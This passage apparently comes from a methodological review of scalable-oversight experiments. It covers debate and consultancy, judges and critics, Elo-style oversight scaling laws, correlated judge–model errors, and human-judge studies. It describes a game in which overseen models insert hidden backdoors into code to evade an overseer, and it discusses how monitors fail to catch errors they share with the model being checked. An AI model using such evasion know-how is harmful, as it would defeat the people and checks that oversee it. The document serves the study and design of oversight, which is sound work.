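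Rebuttals did not explain the benefit either, since a single critique did as well as a full debate for the three pairs that benefited. The two formats led to the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases, so anyone who only needs a verdict can skip the rebuttals. The experiment did not test whether rebuttals help when verdicts are used for training.

#### What predicted success

How much better models were at checking answers than at producing them did not predict whether debate would work. Models in all five pairs were better at checking, solving 60% to 74% of the problems alone and classifying 76% to 91% of answers correctly. But this advantage was also large for the two pairs that gained nothing from debate.

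The outcome depended on whether the critic classified answers clearly better than the judge. To measure this, Elasky and colleagues scored the critic's decision to agree or disagree as a verdict and compared it with the verdicts of a judge that saw only the answer. For gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and for the smaller Qwen pair it was better by only 0.7 points.

The judge also had to check the critic's claims. Elasky and colleagues reviewed a sample of the judges' written reasoning and recorded whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The percentages below are for correct verdicts only.

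| Overseen model and judge | Gain from debate in macro-F1 points (95% interval) | Judge checked, after consultancy | After one critique | After full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and 4.5, puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
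| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% | 25% | 53% |

The last two judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. Each percentage has a margin of error of roughly 10 to 13 points, so the fall from 82% to 16% is far too large to be due to chance, but the fall from 67% to 53% might be.

With only five pairs, this explanation remains a hypothesis. A better critic and a judge who checks always occurred together, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. Both are also capabilities, and the puzzles were much harder than the code problems, which makes it hard to separate the critic's advantage from general ability. The advantage also depends on the prompt. For the larger Qwen pair, the simpler prompt raised the answer-only judge's score from 0.661 to 0.746, which narrowed the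 gap to the critic.

#### What the judge contributes

For the three pairs that benefited, the judge's score after reading the critic was within three points of the critic's own score. Adopting the critic's verdict would have worked about as well. The debate scores therefore depend mainly on the capability of the stronger model, the critic. A weaker judge becomes valuable if it can resist a critic that is wrong or dishonest, but the critics here were free to take the side they believed in, so the experiment provides little evidence about this. A designer could test it by instructing some critics to mislead. Either way, the designer should report the critic's verdicts as a baseline.

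Similar gains in macro-F1 can also come with very different changes in the catch rate. With one critique, the Qwen judge accepted 35 points fewer of the wrong answers than when it saw only the answer, with hardly any change for right ones. The Opus judge, which had been too sceptical, accepted 33 points more of the right answers after one critique, but also 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. That 8.5-point rise is only about four puzzles, because Opus 4.6 gave so few wrong answers. Still, a developer who mainly wants to stop bad answers would view the two results very differently.

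Errors in the answer key can also look like an effect of the protocol. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, judges who saw debates endorsed 90% of the answers that the key marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. Elasky and Nakasako traced the difference to faulty tests and unclear task descriptions. Debaters could truthfully defend a program that met the description but failed a mistaken test. A later review found at least one flaw in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. Holding both models fixed does not remove this problem, because the same faulty key can penalise one protocol more than another.

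### A ranking that changes with the judge

Which of two protocols is better can depend on the strength of the judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two models try to settle their disagreement. The models look for the premise or step on which they differ, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the discussion. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the new protocol beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges but lost to it by averages of 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. These averages come from one pair of models and three question sets, so the reversal is uncertain.

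The main result has a problem that a crossed design would not reveal. Jiang and colleagues used difficult science and general knowledge questions on which exactly one of the two models was right. Averaged over two pairs of models and two weak judges, accuracy was:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Settling the disagreement | 62.1% |
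| Always trusting the better of the two models | 64.6% |

Picking one of the two answers at random would score 50%, so debate only narrowed the options to two. Having the models settle their disagreement did much better than debate, but no better than trusting the stronger model. When the two models agreed, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often the models persuaded each other of the truth. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. If that assumption fails, a judge that accepts nearly every agreed answer provides almost no protection.

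### Separate ratings for judge and overseen model

Designers also want to know how oversight will change as both models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, crossed up to 14 models with each other in four games, so that every model played both the overseer and the model trying to defeat oversight. In each game they gave every model two ratings, one for each role. The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess. If *O* is the overseer's rating and *M* is the overseen model's,

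probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((*M* − *O*)/400)).

Equal ratings give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives the overseer 64%.

Engels and colleagues then relate each rating to the model's general ability. They expect the rating to be flat at low ability, rise in the middle, and be flat again at high ability, and they assume the rise is a straight line. Below some level a player can't play the game at all, and above another, extra ability brings no benefit, as in noughts and crosses between two perfect players. They tested this shape on a simple counting game with a known winning strategy, and it fitted reasonably well. In the other games they kept the flat parts only where the data supported them.

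The slope of the rising part is the number of rating points a model gains in that role for each point of general ability. Suppose the overseer's slope is 0.5 and the overseen model's is 0.2. If both models gain 200 points of general ability, the overseer's rating rises by 100 and the overseen model's by 40, so the overseer's lead grows by 60 points. If the slopes were reversed, oversight would get worse as both models improved. So when the gap in general ability stays fixed, the difference between the slopes determines how oversight changes as both models improve.

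#### Debate as an example

In the debate game, two debaters argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds and a judge picked the winner. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the judge's rating rose with general ability, while the debaters' rating barely changed. Engels and colleagues found a similar pattern on story questions and logic puzzles, but on a set of yes/no questions both ratings were mostly flat as general ability increased. They consider the TruthfulQA result promising because it suggests that a judge could remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

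To support this conclusion, the experiment would also have to measure the judge's accuracy on the same questions without debate. A more capable judge probably knows more of the answers to TruthfulQA before the debate starts, so its rating would rise even if it ignored the debaters. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the slope comes from debate. In the invented two-by-two table, the strong judge also did better with debate than the weak one, although debate helped it less.

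The debaters' flat line also offers only limited reassurance. Engels and colleagues expected it because debate is adversarial, so a more capable model can argue better both for the truth and against it. The flat line doesn't show what happens when a strong deceiver faces a weaker opponent. The sample was also small, with 20 questions from each dataset.

#### Ability or deception

A slope can also mix general competence with skill at evading oversight. In another of the games, the overseen model inserted a hidden backdoor into a program, and the overseer had to detect it. The overseen model won if the backdoored program passed its original tests, produced a wrong output on a chosen input, and escaped notice. More capable models won more often, and their slope was steeper than the overseers'. They won more often because they were better at writing backdoors that worked, but their working backdoors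 were no more likely to escape detection. The overall win rate combines these two skills, so it helps to report separately how often an attack works and how often a working attack goes unnoticed.

#### The measure of general ability

Engels and colleagues measured general ability using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' replies and vote for the better one. Voters also reward style and friendliness, which Engels and colleagues suspect is why some weaker models deviated from the expected line in the counting game. They call the ratings a reasonable but imperfect proxy.

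Engels and colleagues use the slopes to predict the success of whole chains of overseers, so errors in the slopes affect those predictions. Random error in the measure of ability makes estimated slopes too shallow, and a slope near zero could partly result from this error. The models' Arena ratings ranged only from 1103 to 1377, so forecasts for wider gaps depend on the lines continuing unchanged. Someone repeating the analysis could replace the Arena ratings with a capability score based on many benchmarks and check whether the slopes change much.

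### Errors that judge and model share

The Elo formula gives each model a single overseer rating, whichever model it oversees. It has no equivalent of the judge × model term in the regression, so it can't represent a judge that overlooks exactly the mistakes a particular model makes.

Such overlap can decide whether oversight works. In an invented example, the overseen model answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly. Two judges each answer 70 correctly on their own, and each rejects the model's answer whenever it differs from theirs.

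| | Judge with independent errors | Judge who repeats all the model's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 56 | 70 |
| Wrong answers rejected (of 20) | 14 | 0 |
| Judge's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Catch rate | 70% | 0% |
| Error consistency | 0 | 0.74 |

The judges are equally accurate, and the capability gap is 10 points in both cases, but the judge who repeats the model's errors catches none of them.

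#### Measuring the overlap

Error consistency, in the last row, measures how often two models are both right or both wrong, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies, chance agreement is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂), and

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For the two invented judges, chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The judge who repeats all the model's errors agrees with it on 90 questions, so their agreement corrected for chance is (0.90 − 0.62)/0.38 = 0.74. The correction is needed because two independent models that are each 90% accurate agree on 82% of questions.

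Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this measure for questions with several options. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and also uses the probabilities each model gives to the options. They then had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

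More accurate models should get higher marks, so Goel and colleagues also controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlations between a model's similarity to the judge and its marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were significant. This is good evidence of a bias but doesn't prove that similarity causes it. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, and they know of no way to do this.

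*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a judge and another model give the same wrong answer, the judge marks it as correct. Judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company or family.

#### Evidence from crossed designs

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, ran a fully crossed design on questions about medical images. Each of six models judged the wrong answers of all six, without being told which model wrote them. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the 122,364 judgments, with terms for the judge, the model that wrote the answer, the dataset and the question, plus a term for judges assessing their own answers. That last term is a special case of the judge × model interaction, and it separates shared errors from two simpler explanations, that some judges accept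 almost anything and that some models' errors are easy to believe.

All six judges were more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At these ratios, a judge that would accept 60% of another model's wrong answers would accept about 78% to 93% of its own. The judges also favoured their own right answers, but this preference was on average about 7 points stronger for wrong ones, so a general preference for their own answers does not fully explain the result.

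Hiding the answer and asking the judge to solve the question afresh didn't work well as a remedy. In 79% of the cases Jin and colleagues tested, the model arrived at the same wrong answer or a compatible one. These were fairly small models working with images, so this figure may not carry over to leading models or to text.

Choosing a judge from another family helps more. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) paired models from several families with each other on nine sets of problems in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. It scores each pair by verifier gain, the share of accepted answers that are right minus the answering model's own accuracy. In the invented example with 100 questions, the verifier gain is only 0.3 points for protocol A (81/95 − 85/100) and 6.6 points for protocol B (76/83 − 85/100). The score predicts how much accuracy would improve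 if the answering model kept trying until the judge accepted an answer.

Verifier gain was smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged models from other families. More accurate models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. Judges also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were similar to their own. A designer who picks the most accurate judge could therefore catch a smaller share of wrong answers than one who picks a somewhat weaker judge from another developer.

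This also affects how to read the results of Elasky and colleagues. In all five pairs, the judge and the overseen model came from the same family, and the critic was the same model that wrote the answer. When critics were wrong, they mostly endorsed a wrong answer rather than inventing a fault, as expected if they shared the writer's blind spots. A critic from another family might have caught more errors, but this experiment can't show whether it would have, because the family never varied.

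#### Whether stronger models or more judges solve the problem

Using another developer's model as the judge may become less effective over time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models on a public leaderboard, leaving out pairs from the same developer, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were better at judging models from other families. These findings can both be true, because a stronger judge makes fewer mistakes overall, even if a larger share of its remaining mistakes coincide with the overseen model's.

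Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of its judges. For *k* judges with an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes (1/*r*). All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

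Judges of different types can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster "decision models" from two vendors and found that their errors were correlated too. It lists several possible causes, including shared training, unstated conventions in the marking scheme and disagreement among the human raters who supplied the reference marks. If a reference mark is wrong, two judges that mark the item correctly will appear to make the same mistake. A designer should therefore recheck the reference marks on items that every judge gets "wrong" before attributing the errors to shared blind spots.

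With an answer key, measuring overlap takes little extra work. The judge answers the questions alone, which most experiments already require to measure uplift, and the experimenter counts how many of the overseen model's errors it repeats. Without a key, agreement between two models could mean that both are right or that both are wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) partly solves this problem by counting the contradictions that two models share. At least one of two contradictory statements must be false, so the count gives a minimum for their shared error. This check misses shared mistakes that are consistent with each other.

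## Running the test with human judges

Two models often make the same mistakes, which is one reason to test oversight with people. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of people and models, compared with 0.60 between those of two leading models, Sonnet and Gemini. But people know things the model doesn't, hold opinions before they hear any argument, and tend to trust a model that is usually right. An experimenter can mistake the effects of any of these for an effect of the protocol.

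### Chatting with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues tested perhaps the simplest protocol of all. People chatted with a language model in any way they liked and then answered a multiple-choice question. One group answered MMLU questions. The other answered QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit, which was too short to read the whole story. Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it. These are the results for the four people per task whom the researchers kept in the analysis:

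| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best of several methods | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model were about ten percentage points more accurate than the model alone, and 18 and 28 points more accurate than they were without help. They reported cross-examining it, for example by resetting the conversation and asking about each option separately. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

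Their confidence rose too, from 54% to 80% on MMLU, which was more than their accuracy justified. On the 84 MMLU questions where the weighted vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which no real overseer would. This could have taught them which strategies worked, but their accuracy improved by an average of only 0.7% from the first half of the assisted questions to the second.

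#### Answering what they knew and deferring otherwise

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed these data and suggested a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. This strategy would score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if no one noticed a flaw in the model's reasoning.

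A rough calculation shows that this strategy would have been good enough. Suppose a person either knows the answer or guesses among four options. Someone who is right 57.2% of the time then knows about 43% of the answers, because 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57. If this person defers to the model on everything else, and the model is as accurate on those questions as on the others, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.656 ≈ 0.80.

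The real participants scored 75.4%. If *k* is the share of answers the person knows and *m* is the model's accuracy, the strategy beats the model by *k* × (1 − *m*). This margin is about 15 points here, but would be only 1.3 points with a model that is 97% accurate.

Recchia and colleagues' own evidence comes from conversation length. On MMLU, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong, and a replication showed a larger difference. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since difficult questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference. People could check quotations against the story in that task, so they may really have been evaluating the model's answers.

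### Judges who know little about the subject

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants probably couldn't answer themselves. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two options, and participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

#### Study 1: conversation

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions by giving a probability for each option, then chatted with GPT-3.5 and revised their probabilities. The model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants first read arguments the model had written for both options.

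Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, but people would have scored 75% by accepting the model's original answers. The group that read both arguments scored 73% and the other group 69%, and their improvements did not differ significantly. In an exploratory analysis, though, reading both arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern with model judges.

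People caught few of the model's errors, which the overall accuracy doesn't show. Each participant had one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, so there were 192 such cases. People ended up right in 72 of them, a catch rate of 37.5%, when a coin toss would have caught half. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer itself during the chat. People drew contradictory statements out of the model or pieced together the right answer from its replies in only 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

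#### Study 2: online research

Participants in the second study had more time, better pay and internet access. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each one, they stated their initial belief, read GPT-4's answer, updated their belief, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

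The research questions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI output and also scored 73%, but their scores had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 points in the two main groups. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 participants in the main experiment. Ten people are too few for firm conclusions, but this pattern is what we would expect if seeing the model's answer moved everyone's score towards the model's 75%.

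After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a second wave of participants, who earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what a person already believes. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to assume that a machine is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it.

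Their explanation is plausible, but the questions themselves may also have been misleading. Someone who had never seen GPT-4's answer might have become more confident in the same wrong option after 20 minutes of searching. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need a larger group of people to research the same questions without seeing the model's answer and report their own confidence before and after.

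#### How much the null results rule out

Recchia and colleagues list several reasons not to generalise from the lack of benefit. They tested only simple protocols and two-option questions, and participants' motivation may have varied. Experts also judged only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better questions might have helped.

The null result is fairly precise for the 48 research questions the study used. The reported standard deviations imply a margin of error of about two points, so a benefit of more than one or two points on these questions is unlikely.

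Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a protocol with human judges had beaten open consultancy with a modern leading model. They also describe an "implicit consultancy" effect, in which a judge who knows or can guess the model's claim may lean towards it before the protocol starts. Someone checking whether a model is safe to release, for example, would probably know that the model calls itself safe. Debate experiments usually avoid this by not telling the judge which answer the model prefers, so they may overstate how well debate would work for a judge who knows.

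### Measuring beliefs before the debate

Carro and colleagues asked people for their answers before and after a debate, and also measured their broader beliefs about the subject. They analysed the answers of 507 people across five versions of the experiment. Each person judged only one question, and the questions covered ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror-image molecules.

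Participants first chose between two general statements, such as that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has managed to build a reliable one. The researchers used this answer to keep roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, removing some responses at random where necessary. Participants then chose between two specific statements, for instance about American policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, and rated their confidence. After the debate or consultancy, they chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the arguments.

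| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence before and after | 58 and 68 | 57 and 73 |

The number of people who changed their minds is more informative than the final accuracy. Consultancy changed more minds than debate did, but almost as many moved away from the correct answer as toward it. It also raised confidence more, although accuracy didn't improve. An experimenter who measured success by confidence would have preferred consultancy.

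A statistically significant gain from debate (*p* = 0.028) and a non-significant change after consultancy don't by themselves show that debate is better. The two changes differ by about 19 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 36, calculated from the counts in the table. The final accuracies differ by only 9 points, and the interval for that difference includes zero. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Debate probably worked better, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. The consultants' sides were assigned, so the experiment doesn't show whether debate would beat open consultancy.

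People who began with the wrong general belief improved most after the debate, from 20% to 44%, but still did worse than a coin toss. Those who began with the right belief went from 62% to 70%.

#### Several judges

Combining several people's verdicts gave the best results. Carro and colleagues afterwards sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. With votes weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Simple majority voting reached 62.5%, which is only two fewer correct groups.

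When people discussed a debate with each other after reading it, their accuracy stayed at about 62% to 63% while their confidence rose from 66 to 71. Independent votes are cheaper and, on this evidence, at least as good.

#### Strong beliefs and weak ones

Carro and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which most people have no strong opinion. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead selected 121 claims about COVID-19 and recruited people with strong and differing prior beliefs to compare debate with consultancy. Debate also did better than consultancy in that study, but Carro and colleagues report that their own participants gained more from debate than Rahman and colleagues' did.

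This could mean that strong beliefs are harder to correct, but the experiments also differed in other ways. Carro and colleagues' participants started with lower accuracy, and each judged only one debate so that earlier debates could not influence their judgment. A cleaner test would measure how strongly people hold their beliefs and compare people with stronger and weaker beliefs within one experiment. Carro and colleagues did find larger gains among people who were less confident beforehand, but the difference was only about four points and not significant.

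### Models as stand-ins for people

Human judges are expensive. Basic pay in Recchia and colleagues' second study was $840 per person, or about $89,000 in total. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from language models. Their results suggest that weak models, though less expensive, are poor substitutes for non-experts.

Without any instructions about what to believe, most of the larger models already chose the right statement around 85% of the time or more before the debate. After the debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, and three others showed no significant change. Using a much weaker model did not solve the problem, as Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

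To make the models more like the human participants, Carro and colleagues instructed them to hold a right or wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4 then started near 50% overall, much as people did, but it responded differently. The table shows accuracy before and after for judges with the wrong general belief:

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% → 44% | 38% → 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, instructed | 13% → 8% | 11% → 21% |

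People improved after debates and Claude improved after consultancies, so testing with Claude instead of people would have favoured the wrong protocol. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since the human groups had only 45 and 32 members and neither group's change was significant after correction. Other models' results were more like those of people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given the same kind of instruction, improved from 4% to 20% after debates.

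An instructed belief also differs from a real one. Carro and colleagues prompted the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave it sufficiently strong reasons. They acknowledge that a model may treat these instructions as conflicting, in which case the experiment partly measures how it resolves the conflict.

Experiments with model judges are still the right test if a model will do the judging in practice, as in much of AI training. They are also useful for finding faults in prompts and software before paying for human judges. But showing that a protocol helps people requires data from human judges, even if the model judges start out equally accurate.

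### Combining people and AI raters

A person doesn't have to judge every answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses for factual accuracy. The AI rater, which searched the web, was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority votes.

The researchers ran the AI rater 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the 62% threshold from the same data, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

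They then tried ten ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. Showing only search results and selected quotations, which left people to draw their own conclusions, worked best and raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied too much on the AI, whose verdicts on these sentences were wrong about 40% of the time. But as the raters gained experience, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help became harmful. A single session with new raters may therefore give a misleading picture of how a protocol will work in regular use.

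The gains almost disappeared on a wider range of tasks. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, combined ratings from more than 420 people with those of GPT-5-mini on questions about knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. The model alone scored 68.9% and the best combination 69.3%, a difference of about four questions out of 952. The model was wrong and people were right on only 8.9% of questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

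Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers to questions on which it was uncertain. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model answered correctly, but only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, which was not significant. Most of the improvement therefore came from people adopting the model's correct answers.

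Shi and colleagues found an even clearer split with newer models and 3,957 safety-relevant questions. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order. In the other, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones and suggested answers to those it was confident about. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer was used as the final one.

| | Overall accuracy | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
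|---|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet | 62.5% → 61.7% | up 7.3 points | 36.7% → 20.6% |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 62.5% → 64.5% | up 11.5 points | 36.2% → 21.8% |

Judged by overall accuracy, Gemini's help looks mildly useful, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors with it. Shi and colleagues describe these as observational comparisons, so other differences between the conditions may have contributed. They also tried to choose automatically between the human and the AI answer to each question. Choosing correctly every time would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%, but on average their methods did no better than always using the more accurate source.

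### Designing an experiment with human judges

#### Measure what people know first

Judges should answer each question and state their confidence before they see any AI output. The experimenter then has an unaided baseline for the same people and questions, and can see who changed their mind and in which direction. Bowman and colleagues used different questions for the unaided condition, so they could not tell whether a particular right answer came from the person or the model.

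Asking judges for an initial decision can affect the result. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on AI advice if they had to decide first. If judges won't do this in practice, a second group that skips the initial decision can show how much difference it makes.

#### Include two kinds of deference

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, comparing people with a baseline of simply trusting the model was enough to show that they did worse than the model they were checking.

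Their reanalysis suggests a second baseline, which keeps the person's initial answer when they were confident and uses the model's answer otherwise. It needs no extra participants, because the experimenter already has both answers. The experimenter should set the confidence threshold in advance or on separate questions. A protocol that beats the first baseline but not the second may only be combining what the person knows with what the model knows, and that benefit will shrink as models learn more.

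#### Score the model's right and wrong answers separately

Shi and colleagues use two conditional accuracies, which any experiment with an answer key can report:

*q*₁ = share of questions the judge gets right, among those the model got right;

*q*₀ = share of questions the judge gets right, among those the model got wrong.

When a question has two options, *q*₀ equals the catch rate. With more options, *q*₀ is stricter than the catch rate, because a judge can reject the model's answer and still choose another wrong one. Comparisons between protocols should use the same set of model answers.

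#### Fix the sample size in advance

The number of wrong answers usually determines how large the experiment has to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates *c*₁ and *c*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each protocol needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*c*₁(1 − *c*₁) + *c*₂(1 − *c*₂)] / (*c*₁ − *c*₂)²

judgments of wrong answers. Detecting an improvement from 40% to 50% takes about 385. If the model is right 75% of the time, that means 1,540 judgments per protocol, or about 32 people answering 48 questions each. If the model is right 95% of the time, it means 7,700 judgments and about 160 people.

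These are minimums, because the formula treats all judgments as independent. In practice, some people are better judges than others and some errors are harder to spot. Recchia and colleagues accounted for their design by simulating their second study beforehand, and found that 106 people would give them a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of four questions out of 48. Xu and colleagues estimated afterwards that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting the 0.4-point gain they observed, so the study can't show whether the gain was real.

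Choosing more questions that the model gets wrong makes the experiment cheaper, but it will probably make judges more suspicious than if they saw one error in 20 answers. The measured catch rate may then be higher than it would be in everyday use. An experimenter who does this should not tell participants anything false about the model's accuracy, and should repeat the comparison on a smaller set of questions with a realistic share of errors.

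## Testing process feedback and written critiques

Non-experts in Recchia and colleagues' first study caught few of a model's errors by chatting with it. They might do better with something smaller to check, such as one step of a solution or a written critique that points to one fault. To test this kind of help, an experimenter needs to know which answers are wrong and where each fault is, because a judge can reject a wrong answer for a bad reason or accept a right answer that was reached through a mistake.

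### Finding the first wrong step

In the usual test of step-level judging, a judge reads a problem and a solution divided into steps, then names the first wrong step or says that every step is correct. For example, the problem might be to find the final price after a shop raises a price of £80 by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%.

1. 25% of £80 is £20, so the price rises to £100.
2. The 25% cut takes off £20.
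3. £100 − £20 = £80.
4. The final price is £80.

The planted error is in step 2. A quarter of £100 is £25, so the right answer is £75. Step 3 subtracts correctly but uses a wrong number, so people could disagree about whether it is also an error. Asking only for the first error avoids that disagreement. A judge who names step 3 and a judge who finds no error both get no credit, although only the second would have accepted the solution.

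Some test solutions should also reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. For example, suppose a problem asks for the final price of an £80 item after a 25% rise and then a 25% cut. A solution might claim that these two changes always lower a price by £5. This gives the correct answer, £75, but the claim is false for any other starting price.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test of this kind, with 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K and three harder sets, two of them at olympiad level. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, so the errors are ones models actually made.

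People with doctoral-level mathematical training marked the first error in each solution. At least three of up to five annotators had to agree, and about 30% of the solutions were discarded during annotation. These may include many of the hardest to judge. The annotators hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions, without which their labels would probably have been worse.

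Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names the exact first error, and *b* the share of correct solutions that it leaves alone. The benchmark's score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*).

The benchmark's F1 score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, not of precision and recall. A judge who never objects has *a* = 0 and scores 0. On Omni-MATH, the hardest set, Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 96.3% of correct solutions but found only 19.0% of first errors. Its F1 score is 31.7%, while the plain average would be 57.7%.

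Because *a* requires the right location, it can be far lower than the catch rate. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao et al., 2026) examined a step-level judge that could not see the later steps of a solution. The judge located the first error in 49.2% of cases, flagged the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. If location is ignored, it rejected about 87% of the flawed solutions. Letting the judge read the later steps cut the share of wrong locations to 15.7%, mainly because it stopped penalising detours that proved useful later in the solution.

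Their tables also allow a comparison over time. Math-Shepherd, GenPRM and GPRM are reward models trained to judge steps, while the other two are general reasoning models given only a prompt.

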